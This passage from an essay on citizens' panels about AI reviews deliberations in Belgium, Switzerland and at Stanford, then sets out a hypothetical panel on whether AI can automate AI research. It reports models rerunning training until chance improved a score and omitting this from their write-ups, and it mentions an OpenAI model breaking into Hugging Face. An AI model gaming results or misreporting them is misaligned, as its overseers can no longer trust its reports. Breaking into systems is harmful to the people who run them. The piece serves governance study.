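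The panel had little chance to influence the EU's AI Act, because negotiators had agreed on it two months before the panel's first weekend. Press Club Brussels reported that the citizens' concerns about deepfakes and AI's environmental effects went beyond what EU policy covered. The ministry promised to pass the citizens' work on to politicians, but it had asked for broad "visions" instead of recommendations, so politicians had few specific proposals to accept or reject.

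### Forty citizens at a Swiss university

The AI Center at EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for a citizens' assembly over four days in November 2025. The center and a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, paid for the assembly, and the center organized it with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specializes in such assemblies, designed and ran it.

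EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organizers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire about AI, 177 offered to attend, about 2.5 percent of those invited. These volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. The organizers weighted the lottery to correct for such differences, but, as in Denmark, they could choose only from people willing to give up their weekends.

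The citizens heard from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, Olga Baranova of the technology policy group CH++ and two members of the Swiss parliament, among others. The organizers set no list of questions. Working in groups, the citizens proposed issues, voted on them and narrowed eight clusters to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, distinguishing human creations from AI output, and responsible practices. They then wrote 20 proposals, voting when they had to choose between them. They wanted a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit companies' and users' ethical compliance.

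The report presents the proposals exactly as the citizens approved them in French, but gives no vote counts or minority opinions. Perhaps there was little dissent. In a closing survey of 39 participants, average satisfaction with the final report was 10.4 out of 11, and nobody gave a negative rating.

In one proposal, the participants asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL had organized the assembly, helped pay for it and supplied its main speaker. The participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and respondents to the earlier questionnaire trusted universities far more than technology companies to develop AI responsibly (57 percent against 10 percent). The participants might well have made the same proposal under another organizer, but EPFL's interest in the funding makes it harder to be sure.

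The choice of speakers may also have affected what the citizens left out. In the questionnaire, 63 percent of respondents worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, yet none of the 20 proposals deals with that danger directly. The published program covers how AI works, energy, open models, digital sovereignty, data security and regulation, but lists no session on loss of control. A panel on AI risk needs informed critics among its speakers, as did the Danish panel that assessed environmental economics. For AI risk, that means including both people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't.

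The EPFL AI Center calls the proposals a "working basis" for further reflection. Its report does not mention any authority that has agreed to respond to them.

### A forum backed by six companies

In the same month, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online forum where 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were partners in the project.

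Stanford used a method called deliberative polling. Participants answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. They don't write a joint statement, so nobody is under pressure to accept a common text. The results show how many people hold each view, but the participants have no say in how the organizers summarize their opinions.

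According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if agents had to protect privacy or get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

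### What the citizens meant by "control"

The Belgian organizers chose not to begin with a definition of AI. They wanted to start from what citizens thought and felt, and worried that a formal presentation would set the terms of the debate. On the first day, the citizens tried 15 applications, and on the second, experts answered their questions about what AI is. Petit and Oleart object that the early discussions lacked a shared understanding of AI. They think the demonstrations filled the gap, along with a list of suggested books and films that included *Blade Runner 2049* and a book by Microsoft's president.

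A single official definition can exclude some dangers before the discussion starts, but without a definition, people may use the same word to mean different things and not notice. The organizers could have given the citizens three or four competing definitions and asked which one suited each question.

All three exercises endorsed some form of human control, but not necessarily the same one. The Belgian participants made "human in the loop" one of two foundations for developing AI. The Swiss participants adopted the motto "AI, good servant, bad master" and wanted to limit AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously. In the Stanford forum, a typical safeguard was a user's final approval.

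Suppose an agent compares 200 pension funds, picks one and asks its user to click "approve". This would meet the Stanford participants' condition, but it might not satisfy the Swiss participants, who did not want AI to make decisions for them, because the agent has rejected 199 funds the user never saw. The button also protects only users who check the choice, and in the experiment cited in the Safety Report, people corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took effort. A company that added the button could truthfully say it had followed the public's advice on human control, but only as the Stanford participants understood it.

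When participants in the Stanford forum considered risk, they were mainly thinking about an agent that might mishandle someone's health or money. Their openness to "higher-risk applications" is therefore not evidence that they would accept the risks in the Delphi study, which included a million deaths.

The Swiss citizens often left definitions to others. They wanted "responsible" use of AI, but asked for legislation and an audit body to set and check the criteria. They proposed a label for human creations, but didn't say whether a novel would qualify if its author used AI to correct the grammar. This division of labor is reasonable if the authority that writes the definition has to publish it and hear objections.

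### Changes of opinion

The Belgian organizers gave the citizens the same questionnaire at the beginning and the end. The citizens rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |

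These figures are weaker evidence than the official report suggests when it says they "clearly confirm the transformative nature of citizen panels". According to Petit and Oleart, the organizers were concerned that participants had been so critical of AI in the early sessions, and chose different experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. The rise in trust may partly reflect that decision. The employment score is also hard to reconcile with the citizens' text, which warns of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions.

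There was no control group either. To estimate the effect of deliberation, researchers survey similar people who do not take part and calculate

effect = change among participants − change in the control group.

If trust had risen by 0.3 points among Belgians who did not take part, for example, the panel would account for 0.9 of the 1.2-point rise. The Swiss participants also reported a significantly more favorable view of AI by the end, in the statistical sense, but the report again mentions no control group.

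Stanford used control groups in earlier forums it ran with Meta. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,545 participants from four countries with 1,108 people who did not deliberate. A later forum had about 900 participants in five countries and a control group of about 1,000, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* reports that participants had more positive views of AI after one of the Meta forums.

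A control group can show that the forum changed people's minds, but not that the briefing was fair, since one-sided material might change them even more. Organizers could test the briefing by giving randomly chosen groups different versions, one written by AI's critics and one by its supporters, and comparing the groups' conclusions. Discussion does not always make people more favorable to a technology. Participants in the American forum of 2008 became more cautious about human enhancement.

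### Briefings that go out of date

Any panel's material goes out of date, but material on AI can do so before the organizers publish the results. In October 2025 Stanford asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers software that makes decisions in areas such as hiring, health care and housing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports control groups of 273 and 67 people.

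The law had not yet taken effect. Around the same time, Colorado's governor asked businesses, educators and consumer advocates to resolve a long dispute over it. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports that by March 2026 they had agreed on a framework to replace the law. The participants' views on what a rejected job applicant is owed may still help legislators write the new rules, but their views on particular clauses of the old law are much less useful.

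The technology changes too. The November forum on agents took place eight months before the first reports that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. Participants might have wanted safeguards beyond an approval button if they had known about the break-in.

The Belgian organizers kept technical details out, arguing that citizens' expertise is "social and human, not technological" and that details could soon be obsolete. Even so, the citizens' report relies on an estimate that 7 percent of jobs will disappear, which later evidence could overturn. Broad visions also last longer partly because they contain few specific commitments.

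Stanford's answer is to repeat the exercise, and it has announced a second forum for 2026 with more companies and a wider range of topics. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that advised on the first forum, argues for moving quickly because companies are already releasing agents and are in effect deciding the rules now. Repeating the forum is a good answer if organizers keep some questions the same and invite some of the same people back, as with the surveys proposed for NeurIPS.

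Citizens could also state the facts their advice depends on. "Agents may make small purchases without approval as long as refunds are easy and errors are rare" is more useful than "we trust agents with low-risk tasks", because a reader can check later whether refunds are still easy and errors still rare.

### When AI companies are the sponsors

According to *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned deliberative projects by 2024. A company that commissions such a project may ask only questions whose answers it can accept. Meta lists the guiding questions of the 2025 forum as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question covers whether companies should be releasing agents yet. The government-sponsored Belgian panel had a similar limit, according to Petit and Oleart,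 who complain that its questions took AI's continued development for granted.

To guard against bias, Stanford had outside academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, check the briefing material for balance and accuracy. Some of them also answered participants' questions. Such review makes false or slanted statements less likely, but it does less to prevent bias in the choice of topics, especially if reviewers see the material only after the sponsors have set the agenda.

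The companies say they want the public's guidance. Meta's Rob Sherman said that technology serves people better "when it's grounded in their feedback and expectations". Cohere's Joelle Pineau said the results underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already priorities for the company. In Stanford's announcement, neither names a product or policy that their company will change. The forum may still have had an effect, but outsiders could judge this more easily if each company published its plans beforehand and then explained what it had changed.

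Another fear is that companies will use these forums to argue that governments need not regulate them. OpenAI addressed this in 2023, when it offered grants for experiments in public deliberation. It described its efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for regulation and said that AI needs strong public oversight, according to Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes*. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, see promise in the early company projects and propose the "Democracy Levels", a scale for judging how democratic such processes are. A forum whose sponsor may ignore the results can still help the sponsor learn what people think, but it gives the public little power.

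In September 2026 the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, called for a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development, independent of both AI companies and national governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues that rival companies and countries would slow down only if they trusted one another to do the same, and that this requires a witness they all find credible. The Noema essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* also calls an assembly the better option but warns that there may not be time to build one. It proposes a quick global consultation through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, because the companies that run them can reach more people than anyone else can. Those companies would then run the channel through which the public judges them, so outsiders would need to control the questions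 and be able to audit the count.

A parliament is a more usual sponsor, and Ireland's may soon have the chance to sponsor a panel on AI. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Irish parliament's AI committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026. Ireland had already held a citizens' jury on AI in health care, in which 24 people met between September and December 2024 and called for strong regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

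## A worked design: can AI automate AI research?

In October 2026, two research groups published seemingly opposite answers to the question of whether AI can automate AI research. One found that the best AI model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, while the other found that leading models could not invent a training method nearly as good as a recent human one. Governments care about the answer because an AI that can do AI research could help build its successor, and development might then move faster than attempts to control it. The question also suits a structured consensus process because people who argue about it use "automate AI research" to mean at least three things: choosing experiments efficiently, producing work that experts accept, and replacing a laboratory's staff.

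### Choosing experiments efficiently

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave AI models eight research problems, on subjects such as selecting the data to train a language model. Each came with a quick, automatic score for any solution. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Human experts, 24 in all, worked under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. They measured efficiency as

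expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time,

when both reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, which means matching a result that took an expert 40 hours of computing in about 17. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems and the results differed greatly between them.

This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Both trends come from the same experiments, so two people citing TasteVal can disagree about whether progress is accelerating if they are using different measures.

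*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a similar success. AI agents developed training methods to correct ten known kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Success again meant scoring well on benchmarks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of their problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although with so few problems that could be chance.

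The models in TasteVal also did not choose what to work on, so Hall and Myers (2026) go too far in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* when they describe this kind of result as a doubling of AI's "ability to self-direct research". This matters because in their own test, in political economy, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

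If "automate" means choosing experiments efficiently, then, the evidence supports a yes for problems that a person has chosen and a computer can score.

### Producing work that experts accept

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one question to each agent. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference. On a scale where 6 is a strong accept, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1.

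The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgment was worse. They abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, they added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. But a repeat of one experiment with a different company's model failed for mostly the same reasons.

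For a different task, the research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method, and compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. A laboratory saves much less time if it has to check every result for this.

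Epoch set a demanding comparison by choosing a paper that had succeeded. Many human researchers with the same budget would presumably have failed too. The models' submissions also don't prove that AI cannot invent. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of them and found none with a component that was new to the literature, but by the same classification none of the human experts' submissions had one either.

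Other tests are consistent with the evidence from the rejected papers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for a coin toss. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that in November five models fell short of the target on 25 machine learning problems for which they could design their own experiments and measures of success.

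The evidence therefore supports answering "no" to this meaning of the question for the models researchers tested. Several of those models were no longer the best available when the results appeared.

### Replacing a laboratory's staff

METR (2026), whose findings the forecasters tried to predict, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR was uncertain but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

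METR's staff also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the resulting assessment. METR estimated that the company's scores on a combined benchmark were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. But it reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

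These findings are compatible, because a company can speed up its research without replacing anyone. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work on a project and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. The project then goes

1 / (1 − *f*)

times as fast. If AI does half the work, the speed doubles. If it does 90 percent, the speed rises tenfold, and the company still can't finish a project without people.

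In a pilot experiment described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people who used Fable 5 to make a training program run faster needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of an older model, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. This shows how much a better model helps a person, but it doesn't show what the model can do on its own.

The most direct attempt at replacement is *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tested AI on Epoch employees' regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65 percent on average. Epoch could not necessarily dismiss 65 percent of its staff, since a job can depend on the tasks that AI still fails. A leading laboratory might also get a different result, because Epoch studies AI and does not build frontier models. No public evidence yet supports the claim that AI could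 replace such a laboratory's staff.

### What people still disagree about

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI was already good enough to "automate a major component of AI R&D" and speed up the people doing it. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that agents cannot yet do open-ended research alone. Both claims can be true. If the two sides dropped the word "automate", as Chalmers recommends, this part of their dispute would disappear.

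People would still disagree about a factual question, how much of the work at a leading laboratory consists of problems that a computer can score. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* openly assumes that much of AI research is software engineering. If that is right, TasteVal is a better guide to the pace of progress than the two rejected papers. If progress depends on open-ended research, the rejected papers matter more. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which is the case. People also disagree about how soon models will learn to handle open questions and, as a matter of values, about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

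### The question and the panel

The following process is hypothetical. Suppose a parliamentary committee has to decide whether AI companies must report how much of their research AI does. The committee would be a good sponsor because it would use the findings, as Medicare did after the liver transplant conference. It would promise to explain in writing any departure from the findings, so that it couldn't simply ignore them, as the Danish Parliament's environment group was free to do with a citizens' statement.

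"Can AI automate AI research?" does not qualify as a question for the panel. NIH wanted questions that evidence could answer, and the answer to this one depends on the wording. Three narrower questions do qualify:

- On research problems that a computer can score, can the best AI systems match experts without using more computing time?
- Starting from an open question and working alone, can they usually produce papers that specialists would accept at a leading conference?
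- Could a leading AI company keep improving its models at the same pace for a year without its research staff?

All three concern systems that are publicly available on a fixed date. The design leaves the committee to decide whether companies should have to report, because the mammography panel got into trouble when a question of values became mixed up with its findings.

The panel would be neutral rather than balanced, because NIH's balanced panels tended to deadlock. Its nine members would have no financial interest in AI companies and might include statisticians, laboratory scientists from other fields, software engineers and an economist who studies research. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They and Clark would be valuable as witnesses, the role Jacoby wanted for partisans.

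Advocates for each side would exchange statements of fact and cross-examine each other on the disputed ones, the step NIH left out. Both sides would probably accept that reviewers rejected the two papers. They would spend their time debating whether a newer model would have done better.

Before the hearing, 15 citizens chosen by lottery would meet for two weekends to review the definitions and their likely uses. The liver transplant panel ruled on the word "experimental" without discussing what insurers would do with it. A lay group could catch a similar problem here, for example by asking whether a company might use the finding about scored problems to tell investors that it had "automated research". The citizens could also add a question, in case the planners had missed an important one. The planners of the Reye's syndrome conference left out the question that parents most needed answered.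 The citizens would not vote on the answers, since nothing in the Danish record suggests that lay people can settle technical disputes between experts.

### Two sets of ratings and two panels

Each panelist would privately rate the answer "yes" to each question from 1 (certainly wrong) to 9 (certainly right), once before the hearing and again after the discussion. RAND's panels worked this way. Such ratings would have revealed the geneticists' disagreement in 1956. Panelists could also tick "cannot judge", and would rate the certainty of the evidence separately, as GRADE requires.

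Early ratings also protect against hindsight bias. Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their coauthors for predictions before sharing any results. The median respondent gave the agents' papers a 30 percent chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, which did not happen. Without the survey, some of them might now believe they had expected the engineering to go well.

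The panel would use RAND's usual agreement rule, which for nine members requires at least seven ratings to fall in the three-point range that contains the median. The organizers would publish the rule before anyone votes, because the Delphi study appeared with three versions of its agreement rule.

A second panel, drawn at random from the same list of candidates, would attend the same hearing but discuss and vote separately. RAND's hysterectomy panels often disagreed with one another, and so do scientific reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues report that when two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. "Papers that specialists would accept" is therefore a noisy standard, and any test against it needs several reviewers per paper. A second panel cannot correct for a poor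 choice of witnesses, because both panels hear the same ones.

The whole process would take nine weeks:

| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Citizens review the definitions; staff collect the evidence |
| 4–5 | Advocates exchange statements of fact |
| 6 | Panelists read the evidence and give their first ratings |
| 7 | Two-day hearing, separate discussions, second ratings |
| 8 | Staff draft the statement from the ratings; panelists correct it and write dissents |
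| 9 | Publication |

Staff would write the draft so that panelists need not work late into the night, as NIH's did.

### Dissent, challenges and an expiry date

Individual ratings would stay anonymous, but any panelist could publish a signed dissent of up to 100 words. Unlike in the Delphi study, critics would then know whom to question. A dissenter would have to name the disputed finding and the evidence that would settle it. The forecasters' search for cruxes suggests that identifying such evidence is hard but possible.

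Anyone could challenge the statement while it was in force. NIH had no duty to answer people who found mistakes in its statements, so this design adds one. A challenger would identify a sentence and allege a factual error, missing evidence, inconsistent use of a definition or a broken rule. Disagreeing with someone's values would not be enough, much as Danish experts could correct only the facts in a citizens' statement. A reviewer who had sat on neither panel would reply publicly within 30 days. If the reviewer upheld the challenge, both panels would rate the affected question again.

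METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how useful such narrow objections can be. In May METR (2026) objected that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and a reader can accept one of these judgments while disputing the other.

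The statement would expire after six months. NIH waited five years before it labeled a statement "historical", which would be far too long for AI. If the efficiency measured in TasteVal kept doubling every three months, it would quadruple in six months and grow about a millionfold in five years. The millionfold figure is not a credible forecast, but even a fourfold gain could change the panel's answer. The statement would lapse sooner if independent reviewers accepted several papers that AI had produced alone from open questions. Once it lapsed, the committee could not cite it as current until both panels had voted again.

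### A specimen statement

The statement might look like this. The votes and the dissent are invented.

> Our findings concern AI systems publicly available on December 1, 2026, and do not use the phrase "automate AI research". **All votes are invented.** On research problems that a computer can score, the best systems match experts without using more computing time (panel A: 8 of 9; panel B: 7 of 9; moderate certainty). Working alone from an open question, they cannot usually produce papers that specialists would accept (panel A: 7 of 9; panel B: 8 of 9; low certainty, because the main tests used older systems). They could not replace a leading company's research staff (panel A: 9 of 9; panel B: 8 of 9; low certainty, because key evidence is confidential). We disagree about whether the finding on open questions will still hold at the end of 2027 (panel A: 4 yes, 4 no, 1 cannot judge; panel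 B: 3 yes, 5 no, 1 cannot judge). [Name] of panel A dissents: "Eight scored problems are too few for the first finding. Similar results on 30 would persuade me." This statement expires on June 1, 2027, and anyone may challenge it before then.

### Ties to AI companies

Few people who understand AI research are independent of the companies that do most of it. The experts in TasteVal had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also disclosed that a member of the team assessing Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. If an evaluator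 as careful as METR has such ties, organizers may not be able to find 18 AI researchers without them.

They don't need to, because most of a panel's work is judging evidence. A statistician can tell whether eight problems are enough, and a biologist knows what it means for an experimenter to repeat a trial until the result looks good. Specialists with declared ties could advise the panels without voting and give their own ratings. The organizers would publish those ratings separately, because the summary ratings of RAND's aneurysm panel hid a split between surgeons and other doctors. The neutral members would still depend heavily on the witnesses for anything technical, a problem that cross-examination reduces but doesn't remove.

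### Confidential evidence

Much of the best evidence on whether AI can replace research staff is inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material, but outsiders cannot check the ones that did.

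Redaction can also change readers' impressions. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that the company said the speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public sentence was not false, but "about two" would have told readers more.

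The panels could deal with this by voting twice on the affected question, first on the public evidence alone. Two members of each panel would then read the confidential material under a secrecy agreement and tell their colleagues what they concluded, and everyone would vote again. The statement would include both results. If panel A moved from 5 of 9 to 9 of 9, readers would know that its finding rested largely on evidence they could not see.

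The company could remove trade secrets from the text but could not edit the conclusions. METR has worked both with and without company editing. For its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. For an earlier report on several companies, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies decided which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. The panels should insist on the earlier report's terms, and the statement should name any company that refuses them.

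The reviewer who handles challenges would need to see the same confidential material, or nobody could contest a finding based on it. Even then, outsiders would be trusting one more person instead of checking the evidence themselves. Because such a finding is harder to contest, the panels should lower its certainty rating.

### A field that moves faster than the panel

Even a nine-week process can produce results that are out of date by the time they are published. New models appeared after Epoch built its test but before it published the results, and they had probably learned the human method during training, so the test no longer measured invention. METR made its observations about Mythos 5.2 in September, but when it published them in November, it directed readers to a newer assessment based on much more evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty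 and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

Each finding covers systems as of a fixed date, so a newer model cannot make it false, but could make it useless to a committee drafting a law for next year. The panels therefore also vote on a forecast. When the statement expires, the same people could answer the same questions after a one-day remote hearing on new evidence, and the committee could see whether opinion was moving and how fast. Organizers would have to keep recruiting researchers with unpublished work to build new tests, since a model may have memorized the old ones.

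### Using the dissent against the panel

An AI company could use a signed dissent to dismiss the panels' findings, as the Atomic Energy Commission used the geneticists' disagreement. A company that is selling shares may also want investors to believe that its AI can do research and legislators to believe that the danger is remote. It could accurately quote the finding on scored problems to investors and the finding on staff to legislators.

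Publishing the dissent beside the vote makes selective quotation easier to expose, though no format can prevent it. Anyone who quotes only the one panelist who doubted the finding on scored problems can be asked about the other eight. Leaving the dissent out would be riskier, because a panelist could later go to the press and accuse the organizers of hiding it.

The panels could also vote on what they would support despite their disagreement. Members who expect AI to write acceptable papers by 2027 and members who don't might all want companies to report how much of their research AI does, since the reports would help show who was right. If 16 of the 18 panelists voted for this, a company could not credibly use their disagreement about 2027 as a reason to keep the figures secret. The committee would still have to decide whether the reports justified the burden on companies.
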